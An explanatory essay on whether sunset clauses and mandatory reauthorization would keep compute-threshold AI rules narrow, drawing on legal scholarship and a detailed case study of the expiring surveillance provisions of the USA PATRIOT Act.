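# Sunset clauses and mandatory reauthorization for compute-triggered AI rules

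## What is a sunset clause on a compute-triggered AI rule?

A sunset clause ends a law, a power or an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The vote that renews it, with or without changes, is called a reauthorization.

A compute-triggered AI rule applies only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or to the cloud companies that sell such power. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, the first such rule in force came with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. These rules are aimed at a few very large developers, and an expiry date is one proposal for keeping them that narrow.

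### Training compute

Training a model means using a large body of data to adjust its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. People write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 FLOP is ten times as much.

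FLOP, the total number of operations used in a training run, is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 10,000 such chips for about a year. Real runs need more time or more chips because chips rarely work at their peak.

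There is no agreed standard for which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run. The EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. In 2024 the difference was usually small because fine-tuning typically took about 1 percent of the compute of pre-training, but developers have since begun using much more compute in the later stages. Changing the counting method changes who the rule covers, even if the threshold stays the same.

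Legislators had two practical reasons to choose compute. One is that companies can estimate the compute for a large training run before it starts, using the model's design and the amount of data, so a duty can apply before release or even before training. Tests of what a model can do are possible only during and after training, and evaluators still disagree about how to run them.

The other reason is cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that computing costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26. These estimates exclude staff and assume a chip rental price they call rather optimistic. A high enough threshold therefore leaves out universities, start-ups and most companies. A cloud provider can also check how much compute was used from its own records, without seeing the model or the data, which makes it useful to place a duty on the provider.

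Compute is a poor measure of danger, though. More compute tends to mean fewer errors, fewer errors more capability, and more capability more risk, but each link is loose. Some specialised biology models need little compute and may still be hazardous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, so a model below the threshold may match one that was above it a year or two earlier. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve as an initial filter to select models for scrutiny, and that it generally should not determine which safeguards the developer must adopt.

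### Three kinds of rule

The lightest kind is a reporting duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Department of Commerce, proposed one in the Federal Register (2024). Any American company or person planning a training run above 10^26 operations within six months would have had to notify the bureau by email each quarter. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions on topics including the security of the training process, ownership of the model's weights (its finished parameters) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. A second trigger would have covered owners of very large computing clusters, whether or not they trained anything.

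A compute threshold can also trigger safety duties. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. If the Commission agrees, it exempts that model from the duties without changing the threshold.

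Cloud-oversight rules place the duty on the seller of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to tell the government when a foreign person used their service to train a large model that could help in malicious cyber activity. The order behind the proposal left the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models met that description and to update that decision.

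Both the bureau's reporting proposal and the training-report part of its cloud proposal rested on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on entering office. A newer federal rule reaches cloud computing through export controls. *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, reports that since 19 November 2026 suppliers of advanced chips have needed an export licence if they know that the chips will give customers tied to China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". This unit measures how fast data centres can compute, not how many operations a training run uses.

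### What "narrow" means

How narrow such a rule is depends on whom it covers, what it requires of them, what the state may do with the information, and how long the rule lasts. The bureau's two proposals show why considering only one of these factors is not enough.

The bureau estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting proposal's thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The proposal's definition of "company" included universities and research centres, but nearly all of them fell below the thresholds.

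The duties were less fixed. The bureau's questions had to address the listed topics but "may not be limited to" them, and the last topic on the list was other information on safety, reliability or national security concerns. The bureau could have asked the same 15 companies for much more without amending the rule, so a duty that began as a quarterly email might have required a good deal of engineering work a few years later.

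The reporting proposal treated submissions as confidential business information, which the government could publish only if the President determined that withholding it would harm the national defence. The cloud proposal, the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, gives handling law enforcement requests as one reason for keeping customer records. A customer file that helps to spot a foreign training run can also help in an ordinary criminal investigation without any change to the compute threshold.

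Duration covers both how long the rule lasts and how long a single company stays subject to it. Under the reporting proposal, a developer that had notified once would have had to keep confirming for the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

These measures can move in opposite directions. One bill might raise the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, which would exempt some developers, and also let the police search the reports. Widening a rule can be justified. If better algorithms bring dangerous capabilities within reach of smaller training runs, the rule may need a lower threshold to do its original job.

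The worry is that the rule will widen even if no one has made the case for widening it. A fixed threshold covers more developers as training runs grow, and an existing reporting system is easy to put to new uses.

According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP as of July 2024. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that two publicly available models were above that line and about 30 were above 10^25 FLOP. They expected the number of models added to grow each year. They counted models, not developers, and some of those models would fall outside any one country's law. Falling prices also add to the number of companies that can reach a threshold. The amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years, so a training run that costs $70 million would cost about $35 million two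 years later, and more companies could afford it.

The closest recent case of an existing system being put to a new use comes from export control. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. The bureau had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, but it then issued the November 2026 rule under its existing statute. This is a licensing system, not a reporting one, and the government gave a security reason for the change. Still, the case shows an agency extending a system to an activity it had previously treated as outside that system, without a new vote in Congress.

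### Five devices on one invented rule

Drafters have several easily confused ways to stop a rule from outgrowing its purpose. Suppose a statute takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires any developer planning a training run above 10^26 FLOP to notify a ministry each quarter and answer its questions. The statute covers ten developers at the start, when the largest known training run is 10^27 FLOP. The legislature could add any of the following clauses.

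| Device | The clause | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The duty ends on 31 December 2031 unless the legislature renews it. | The duty ends for every developer. |
| Review clause | The ministry must re-examine the rule by 31 December 2031. | The rule continues unchanged. |
| Agency power over the threshold | The ministry may raise or lower the figure of 10^26 FLOP. | The figure stays, and coverage grows with the industry. |
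| Automatic indexing | The threshold is always one tenth of the largest known training run. | The threshold moves by itself, and the rule continues. |
| Coverage trigger | The duty ends once more than 20 developers fall under it. | The rule continues until the 21st developer arrives, then ends. |

The review clause is the mildest of these, because even a review that finds the rule far too broad leaves it unchanged until someone amends the text. Still, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of American federal agencies in which all of them said that periodic reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. The survey also found that agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval to meet.

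An agency can change the threshold faster than a legislature can, but its power to do so doesn't specify whether to raise or lower it. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold, since they bring smaller companies under the rule without making a given model more dangerous, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler recommend that the regulator review the threshold at least every couple of months. In 2024 the bureau expected the number of companies covered by its reporting rule to rise, and noted only that updates to the threshold "may limit" the increase.

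An indexed threshold changes without a new decision, and how it changes depends on the index. A frontier-relative threshold, like the one in the table, rises with the compute used in the largest training run. If that compute grows fourfold a year, about the pace Heim and Koessler report since 2010, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP rises to 4 × 10^26 after one year and 6.4 × 10^27 after three. A developer that keeps training models at 2 × 10^26 FLOP falls below the threshold within the first year.

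An index tied to algorithmic progress instead lowers the threshold over time. Some authors propose to state the threshold in "effective compute", which measures compute at the algorithmic efficiency of a chosen year, much as inflation-adjusted prices use the dollars of a chosen year. If algorithms double in efficiency every nine months, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at the efficiency of January 2027 falls to 5 × 10^25 actual FLOP by October, and the rule covers more developers. Nobody has yet settled how to calculate effective compute. The frontier-relative version is also hard to apply, because the ministry must know the size of the largest run, and its developer may be abroad or unwilling to disclose it.

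A coverage trigger depends directly on the number of developers, the first measure of narrowness, so it needs a reliable count. If the duty ends only when the ministry certifies that 21 developers have crossed the compute threshold, the ministry can keep the rule in force by not counting. The drafters must also decide whether the duty ends for everyone at 21 or continues for the ten largest, presumably the developers the legislature cared about most.

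Only the sunset clause ends the rule for everyone on a date known from the start. Rules can also end without one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which used 10^26 FLOP to identify models subject to export controls. But someone had to decide to rescind that rule, whereas a sunset clause ends a rule without any further decision.

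Drafters of a sunset clause also have to decide what happens after the rule expires. The reversion point is the law that applies if no renewal passes, and in the invented statute it is no reporting duty at all. A savings clause could let the ministry finish inquiries it had already begun. The ministry would also keep five years of reports unless the statute required it to destroy them, so a lapse would stop new reports without limiting what the state could do with the old ones.

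The sunset date determines only the fourth measure, how long the rule lasts. If a legislature renews the statute word for word in December 2031, the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, however many developers have crossed it by then. The legislature can also amend the statute when renewing it and move any of the other three measures in either direction.

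## Why would an expiry date be expected to keep a rule narrow?

A legislature that renews a rule can widen it as easily as narrow it, so the case for sunset clauses needs some reason to expect narrowing. Put together from the writings of its supporters, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. When the expiry date comes, legislators look at the rule again.
2. They might really let it lapse.
3. They know how the rule has worked and whom it has reached.
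4. The people it burdens can make themselves heard.
5. So the legislature renews only the parts that still earn their place.

### What the argument needs

To reconsider a rule, legislators need time and a text they can amend. If the renewal of the invented reporting statute arrives on the last day as one line in the annual budget, they will be voting on the budget as a whole rather than reviewing the statute. Even a proper review may change little. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier compares two periods in which American federal agencies re-examined their own regulations. Between 2001 and 2006, nine agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations and made very few changes. By 2014 this had changed, and a study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or eliminated text 90 percent of the time. A revised rule isn't necessarily narrower, but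 the contrast suggests that the result of a review depends heavily on who is in office.

A rule can realistically lapse only if legislators can accept the law that would apply without it. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the renewal vote and concludes that it depends on whether certain key legislative actors find that permanent law acceptable, not on the temporary policy. If the legislators whose votes decide the matter find it intolerable to have no reporting duty, they will renew even a rule that has grown far too broad, but if they prefer having none, they may let a well-aimed rule expire. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, reaches a compatible view from data on American states, finding that sunsets on rules bring benefits only when they impose genuine legislative oversight and the rule ends if nobody acts.

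Legislators need records, and access to them, to judge how a rule has worked. The records must show how many developers the rule covered, what the ministry asked them and what other agencies did with the answers. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal would have treated company submissions as confidential, so legislators would have needed special access or at least published totals. Relying on the ministry for these records is also awkward, because its own programme is up for renewal.

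Who bears the burden depends on how the rule has widened. A threshold that stays the same while computing gets cheaper burdens newly covered developers, some of which may not have existed when the legislature passed the statute. A longer questionnaire burdens the original ten developers. Giving the police access to a cloud provider's customer files burdens customers, who may never learn of it. If mostly developers testify at a hearing, the legislature could shorten the questionnaire and leave police access unchanged.

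The argument that an expiry date keeps a rule narrow also assumes that legislators vote on the rule's parts separately. In a single vote on renewal, they cannot keep the reporting duty and drop the police access.

### Where the idea came from

Alexander Hamilton used much of this reasoning in Federalist 26 to defend the clause in the US Constitution that limits army funding to two years at a time. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) reads Hamilton as arguing that legislators would have to deliberate again and vote in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would get a regular chance to warn the public.

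Modern sunset proposals targeted agencies. William O. Douglas, who served at the Securities and Exchange Commission under Franklin Roosevelt, recalled repeatedly telling the president that every agency he created should end in ten years, because by then it would likely be stuck in bureaucracy and inertia. The political theorist Theodore Lowi gave a fuller theory in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) summarises his view that Congress's yearly spending votes did too little to check interest groups, because the chamber disregarded members' objections or ruled them out of order. In a later edition, Lowi presented sunset laws as a way to restore the legislature's power to govern agencies by clear law.

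The advocacy group Common Cause turned this into a campaign. Craig Barnes, who headed one of its branches, linked it to "sunshine" laws, which open government to public view: "My God, we've done sunshine, how about sunset?" Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976. By the early 1980s, thirty-five states had laws requiring periodic review of agencies, but most later gave up these broad schemes as costly and of doubtful use.

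Common Cause wanted sunset clauses to dislodge entrenched interest groups, including industries that had captured the agencies meant to regulate them. A sunset on a compute rule has the nearly opposite aim of protecting companies and their customers from a rule that expands beyond its purpose, so the regulated industry's lobbyists would often push for the result the sunset's supporters want.

### Better information or more lobbying?

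Gersen, a law professor, observes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default, which is whether the law continues if Congress does nothing. This matters because passing a law is much harder than blocking one. Opponents of a permanent rule must get a repeal through both houses and past the president. If the rule has an expiry date, its supporters must instead get a renewal through the same process.

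Gersen also shows why the date affects the first vote. Suppose a law is worth *v* a year to some group, and the group values each year's benefit at a fraction *δ* of the year before. If nobody expects repeal or renewal, a permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − *δ*) today, while a five-year law is worth *v* + *δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* + *δ*⁴*v*. If *δ* is 0.9, the permanent law is worth 10*v* and the temporary one about 4.1*v*. The same calculation applies to burdens. A developer facing a duty that costs $1 million a year has about $4.1 million at stake if the duty ends after five years and $10 million if it never ends, so it has less reason to fight the temporary duty. Gersen thinks temporary laws are almost certainly easier to enact for this sort of reason. An expiry date can therefore work against narrow rules, because legislators may accept a broader rule at the outset if they believe it will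 end.

Gersen's main argument for expiry dates is about information. Legislators know more at renewal than they did at enactment. If they passed the law in alarm at a new danger, the alarm has had time to fade. Lobbyists who will need the same legislators again in a few years also have a reason not to mislead them. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can walk away at each one. He would make temporary legislation the default for newly recognised risks.

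He cautions that legislators may give a temporary law less thought because it is temporary. He adds that if they got the policy right the first time, a second vote adds cost and gives opponents a chance to end it.

Gersen's argument is about accuracy, though, and a more accurate rule could be wider, for instance if evidence showed that smaller training runs were dangerous too. Better information narrows a rule only when it shows that the rule has come to cover more than its purpose requires.

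Kysar, also a law professor, doubts that the information gets used. She cites Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov's argument that Congress, which writes and enforces its own procedures, lacks both the ability and the incentive to hold itself to them. Her main example is the "extenders", a group of temporary tax breaks that Congress has renewed since the 1970s. According to a 2003 count, only one extender had expired in twenty-five years. Five of the 21 provisions due to expire in 2008 did so.

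Kysar attributes this to the people who gain from the deadline. When a tax break is due to expire, clients keep lobbyists on retainer and donors return to legislators. She quotes a lobbyist who describes promising a client that he will fight for a permanent break, then settling for a one-year extension, which makes him a hero and secures another year's fees. A member of Congress, asked why the breaks weren't permanent, replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" When President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans wrote to ask that it be extended and improved instead.

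The two scholars disagree most directly about the effect of repeated contact between lobbyists and legislators. Gersen expects it to make lobbyists more honest, while Kysar expects it to make legislators more dependent on the groups they meet at every deadline, so that they may end up acting for those groups regardless of the evidence. She adds that Congress can always amend a permanent law, as it did with the entry ban on HIV-positive foreigners, which it wrote into statute in 1993 and removed in 2008. Her example also shows that amendment can be slow, since the ban stayed in statute for fifteen years.

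Kysar therefore recommends a presumption against expiry dates, with a weaker presumption for emergencies and experiments. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, reply that her case is compelling for tax but she applies it too broadly.

That objection seems at least partly right for compute rules. Companies pay to keep a tax break, but a reporting duty costs them money, so many would lobby to weaken it or let it lapse. The near-automatic renewal of the extenders is therefore a poor guide to what would happen. Legislators could still use each deadline to collect support from companies that want a milder rule. But the more serious danger may be that lobbying defeats a rule the public still needs, which is a different problem from the one Kysar found in the tax code.

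### How well AI fits the argument

AI looks like a good candidate for a sunset clause because compute rules go out of date quickly. If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing fourfold a year, it will be about 1,000 times larger after five years, and the threshold in the invented statute will have fallen from a tenth of that compute to about a ten-thousandth. Nobody drafting the statute could know whether 10^26 would still be a sensible threshold by then. Gersen's case for a second decision is strongest under this kind of uncertainty.

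The same growth is a reason for a short term. Kysar cites Frank Fagan's rule of thumb that a law should expire sooner when uncertainty is greater or change is faster, subject to the burden of legislating again. After two years the largest run would have grown sixteenfold, which is still a lot of growth for a fixed threshold but much less than a thousandfold. Kysar replies that legislators are no better at choosing the right expiry date than at writing the right rule.

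It's less clear whether legislators will overreact when they write the first rule. Gersen's worry about frightened legislatures fits AI, which people associate with catastrophe. Kysar points out that people also underreact, because they weigh immediate losses more heavily than distant ones and dislike giving up what they already have. Lawmakers took decades to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. If the first AI rule is too weak, legislators could strengthen it at renewal, but they could also let it expire.

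The hardest problem is that a few developers hold the evidence about what their models can do, how they were trained and what compliance costs. The threat of another renewal will discourage these developers from misleading legislators only if someone can catch a false claim before then, which requires independent technical staff.

Making a rule temporary can also distort the evidence about its effects. Kysar notes the argument that companies may respond too little to a temporary environmental rule if compliance requires expensive changes and they expect the rule to end. Suppose a statute required developers to protect their model weights for five years. A developer might hire more guards and put off rebuilding its computer systems. The legislature would then see lower costs and weaker protection than a permanent statute would have produced.

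Lobbying power is concentrated as well. The Commerce Department's reporting proposal would have reached 15 companies at most. Kysar draws on the economist Mancur Olson's work on why small groups with a lot at stake organise easily while the wider public stays inattentive. The largest developers will certainly lobby at renewal, presumably for lighter duties, but they have little reason to object to a threshold that has started to catch their smaller competitors. Their pressure could therefore reduce what the rule requires without limiting it to the few developers it was written for.

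### Who has proposed expiry dates for AI rules

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, has argued most often that an expiry date would keep a rule narrow. His article for *The Fulcrum* includes a model clause under which an AI law "expires in two years unless renewed." In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) apply the idea to compute thresholds. They describe California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act as attempts to reach only the very largest models, and argue that many more models than intended have crossed the thresholds or soon will. In their view, a sunset clause shifts the burden of proof to the rule's supporters, who must show that an audit or documentation duty actually reduces risk.

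Some proponents would pair an expiry date with a "sunrise" clause, which delays a law until the agency has the staff and methods to enforce it. They would also write into the statute who will review its effects, what measures they will use, and which findings should lead to revision or repeal.

In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier warns that legislators may win over opponents of a temporary law by promising a faithful review later. The politics then shift, the evaluation omits something critical and the law becomes permanent. A vaguely drafted sunset clause also leaves companies unsure whether to invest in compliance. He proposes setting objective criteria at the start and having university AI law centres carry out independent evaluations. Even so, Dickinson and Frazier doubt that American legislators will follow through, because visible action wins more votes than patient revision.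 They would rather leave most AI harms to the courts, under existing liability law, and keep statutes modest and temporary.

An opinion article in Newsday also lists legislating without an expiry date among the common errors in AI policy. A commentary in Lawfare notes that people defend state AI laws such as California's SB 53 as experiments, although an experiment needs a hypothesis, data and an analysis of results. It adds that a law with no end date tends to stay in force whatever the results are.

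Writers who argue against expiry dates for AI rules are hard to find. The disagreement is mostly about when to act. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would act earlier. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), he asks Congress to pause AI regulation while policymakers learn, whereas with a sunset they learn after the rule takes effect.

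Dean Ball objects to the threshold itself. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argues that legislators have two choices as computing gets cheaper. They can keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, but then the rule covers only the largest companies while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. Or they can leave it near 10^26 FLOP and eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight. Ball would stop using compute to trigger regulation of models, though he would tolerate reporting requirements at the frontier. If he is right, a renewal date only makes legislators face this choice on schedule, and if they narrow the rule, they may lose the safety benefit they wanted from it.

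Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI prefer updating a rule continuously. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, which Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo wrote for a California policy group, recommends that a capable body regularly update which models a policy covers, supported by a statement of legislative purpose and periodic reviews. Such a body could correct a threshold within months, long before a five-year sunset took effect. But the rule would continue even if the body did nothing, and the rule's supporters would never have to win another vote to keep it.

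## What happened to the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act?

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 224 set sixteen new surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. Congress later made fourteen of them permanent. It kept extending the other two, together with a related power from 2004, until all three lapsed in March 2020.

All three amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), under which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance for intelligence purposes. The court works in secret and normally hears only from the government. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, explains what each power added.

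Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps. Before 2001, a wiretap order had to identify the place or line and the company that would help, so it was of little use against someone who kept changing phones. Section 206 let the court issue orders that covered companies not yet identified.

Section 215 covers business records. Under the old law, the FBI could demand records only from common carriers, lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, and it needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended the power to "any tangible thing" and required only a statement that the FBI wanted the records for an intelligence or terrorism investigation.

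The "lone wolf" power of 2004 came out of an August 2001 case in which FBI agents detained Zacarias Moussaoui, whom they suspected of planning an attack with airliners. The FBI concluded it couldn't link him to a foreign power, so it never asked the court for permission to search his laptop. The new power let the court treat a foreigner engaged in international terrorism as an agent of a foreign power without evidence of such a link. Critics said the FBI could have searched the laptop under existing law.

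### The 2006 reauthorization

By December 2005 both houses had passed renewal bills but needed more time to settle the final text. Congress extended the expiring parts twice, to 3 February and then to 10 March 2006 (Doyle, 2006, *USA Patriot Act Sunset*). In March it passed the USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act.

This Act made fourteen of the sixteen expiring provisions permanent. The Congressional Research Service's list of the provisions includes powers to seize voicemail and to use nationwide search warrants for electronic evidence, but also section 223, on civil liability and discipline for privacy violations. Letting all the provisions lapse would therefore have removed a safeguard as well as the powers.

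Congress kept an expiry date for sections 206 and 215 and the lone wolf power, now 31 December 2009, and tightened the two sections. Agents who began a roving tap on a new phone or place had to tell the court and explain why within ten days, or up to sixty if the court allowed it. To get business records, the FBI had to give facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an investigation. One of three senior FBI officials had to approve requests for library, medical, tax and similar records. Companies could challenge an order in court.

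Up to this point, events fit the argument for sunset clauses fairly well. Legislators reviewed the disputed powers, kept them temporary and added limits. Some legislators also used the bill for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service (2005) noted that the House version included port security, heavier terrorism penalties and wider powers of confiscation.

The relevance requirement turned out to be a weak limit. In May 2006, about two months after Congress renewed section 215 and made its wording stricter, the surveillance court accepted the government's position that it could use the section to collect the phone records of most Americans. This greatly expanded the section's reach without a vote in Congress.

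### Nine extensions

| When Congress acted | New expiry date | Change to the provisions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 3 February 2006 | None |
| Early 2006 | 10 March 2006 | None |
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 | Fourteen provisions become permanent; new limits on sections 206 and 215 |
| December 2009 | 28 February 2010 | None |
| February 2010 | 28 February 2011 | None |
| Early 2011 | 27 May 2011 | None |
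| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | None |
| June 2015, a day after the lapse | 15 December 2019 | Ban on bulk collection; new power over call records |
| Late 2019 | 15 March 2020 | None |

Congress changed the text on only two of these nine occasions and just moved the expiry date on the other seven. The December 2009 extension was one section of the annual defence appropriations bill, which had to pass, so members could not vote against the surveillance powers without also voting against the military's budget.

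Little in these seven votes suggests that Congress required evidence that a power was being used before renewing it. In September 2009, as Liu notes, the Justice Department acknowledged to the Senate that it had not yet used the lone wolf power in any investigation. Congress then renewed it six more times. Supporters argued, perhaps rightly, that the power might still be needed one day because terrorist networks had become looser and links to a known group were harder to prove.

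### What members could see

Section 215 is a better test of whether renewal informs legislators, because the government was using it on a huge scale. The fullest account is the 2014 *Report on the Telephone Records Program* by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency in the executive branch.

The National Security Agency (NSA) had collected phone records in bulk since late 2001 on the president's authority alone. From May 2006 it collected them under section 215, using orders that the surveillance court renewed about every ninety days. Some phone companies gave the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The records included the numbers, date, time and duration of each call but not what anyone said, and the NSA kept them for five years.

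An analyst could search the database for a phone number's contacts once one of 22 officials had found reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then look at those contacts' contacts, and at the contacts of that second group. If every phone had forty contacts and none overlapped, one search would cover more than 65,000 numbers.

Congress extended section 215 four times between December 2009 and May 2011 while this programme was secret. Officials briefed the intelligence and judiciary committees of both houses, which also had the court's first order and the government's application. Other members were not allowed to read either document.

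In December 2009 the executive branch gave the intelligence committees a five-page briefing paper and encouraged them to show it to all members of Congress. A member had to read it in a secure room within a limited time, could not copy it, and had to leave any notes behind. Members' personal staff could not get the necessary clearance, so many members had no expert to help them. In 2011 the Senate committee shared an updated paper with all senators, but the House committee did not share it with the rest of the House.

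The paper disclosed a lot, including that the court's orders covered "substantially all" calls handled by certain companies, even calls within the United States. However, it contained no legal analysis, so readers could not learn how a law about relevant records permitted this. It described the need for reasonable suspicion before a search but left out how far a search could then spread. It also mentioned compliance problems but not their extent. In March 2009 the surveillance court had found that the NSA's systems had never been adequately designed to follow the court's rules.

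Independent review came too late to inform Congress's renewal of section 215. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General examined the FBI's use of the section from 2007 through 2009, but its review also covered procedures that the attorney general adopted in March 2013, so it could not have finished before then. By that time Congress had already renewed the section until 2015.

The briefing paper seems to have existed because of the coming renewal, as its title referred to the programmes "affected by" reauthorization. Under a permanent law, members outside the committees might have received nothing. Gersen expected legislators to know more at renewal than at enactment, and those who read the paper did, but they couldn't check it with anyone outside or discuss it in public.

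A compute-reporting rule would be less secret than the phone programme in one respect, because developers would know what the ministry asked them. But other government agencies could keep their use of the answers just as secret.

### Whether renewal had approved the programme

After the programme became public in 2013, the government argued that Congress had approved it by renewing section 215 unchanged. American courts presume that when a legislature re-enacts a law, it knows and accepts how courts and agencies have interpreted it. If the argument had succeeded, each renewal would have strengthened an interpretation that most of those voting had never examined.

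The surveillance court accepted it, reasoning in an opinion reproduced in a FISC (2018) filing that before the 2011 vote many members knew about the programme and every member had the opportunity to learn. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the House committee's decision not to share the paper, though members could still ask officials for a briefing.

The oversight board rejected the argument and concluded that section 215 did not provide an adequate basis for the programme. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and calling all of them "relevant" left the word without any limit. The statute did not provide for daily delivery of records that did not yet exist, and it allowed only the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with the legal conclusion in separate statements.

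The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. A renewal debate is supposed to bring out this kind of evidence, but it became public only in January 2014, nearly three years after legislators' last vote.

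The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had meanwhile sued over the programme. A district court found it lawful, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, reversed that finding in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). The ruling came out on 7 May, less than four weeks before section 215 was due to expire.

The government argued that the full collection was relevant because it might contain useful records, which analysts could find later. The judges in *ACLU v. Clapper* replied that the same reasoning would also cover financial, medical and email records. They expected Congress to debate such a change openly and authorise it in unmistakable language.

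The judges held that re-enacting a statute cannot override its plain meaning. They added that the usual presumption, that Congress adopts an existing interpretation when it re-enacts a law, depends on the interpretation being public, because citizens and interest groups can then object to it and lobby for a change. The government had deliberately kept knowledge of this programme to a minimum, and no court opinion authorising it was public before 2013. The judges accepted that courts don't ordinarily count how many legislators have read an interpretation, but said this was "far from the ordinary case."

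The judgment protects against secret broad interpretations of a statute, but only after someone has exposed them and a court has heard the case. It also does not apply to published interpretations. If an AI ministry announced a broad reading of its reporting power and the legislature then renewed the statute unchanged, a court might well conclude that the legislature had accepted that reading.

### What the 2015 deadline did

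The events of 2015 support the case for sunset clauses much more strongly. In June 2013 *The Guardian* revealed the phone programme from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. By February 2014 the Senate Judiciary Committee, chaired by Patrick Leahy, was holding its fifth surveillance hearing of that Congress (Leahy, 2014, *Statement of Senator Patrick Leahy*). The House passed a bill to modify the programme. A majority of senators wanted to bring a similar bill to a vote, but fell short of the sixty votes needed to end debate. Section 215 was still in force, so the programme continued.

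With the expiry date approaching, another deadlock would end the programme. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, recognised this early and, in an article on Common Dreams (2015), urged readers to ask Congress to vote against renewal that June.

The appeals court's ruling also changed the effect of extending section 215 without amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* (2015) explained that legislators had generally assumed such an extension would let the programme continue, and perhaps count as approval now that the programme was public. After the ruling, a bill to extend the section unchanged until 2020 would at most have preserved the programme while the litigation went on. In a filing quoted in emptywheel's *Beware FISCR Fast Track* (2015), the ACLU's lawyers counted hundreds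 of references to the court's opinion in the legislative debate.

The three powers lapsed on 1 June 2015. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a day later, restoring them until December 2019. The Act also required the FBI, after a six-month delay, to use a "specific selection term", such as a person, account or device, to keep each collection as small as reasonably practicable. An order could then no longer cover everyone in a postal district or every customer of a phone company.

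The 2015 Act also created a new power over call records in international terrorism cases. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had objected that section 215 gave no authority for daily delivery of future records. The Board later noted that the 2015 Act expressly authorized daily delivery, along with the prompt production of a second set of records. In Liu's example, if Alice calls Bob and Bob calls Charles, one order on Alice's number can produce the records of both calls. The government first had to show reasonable suspicion that the number was linked to a foreign power, or its agent, engaged in international terrorism. Far fewer people's records were at risk than before, but daily collection now had a clear legal basis.

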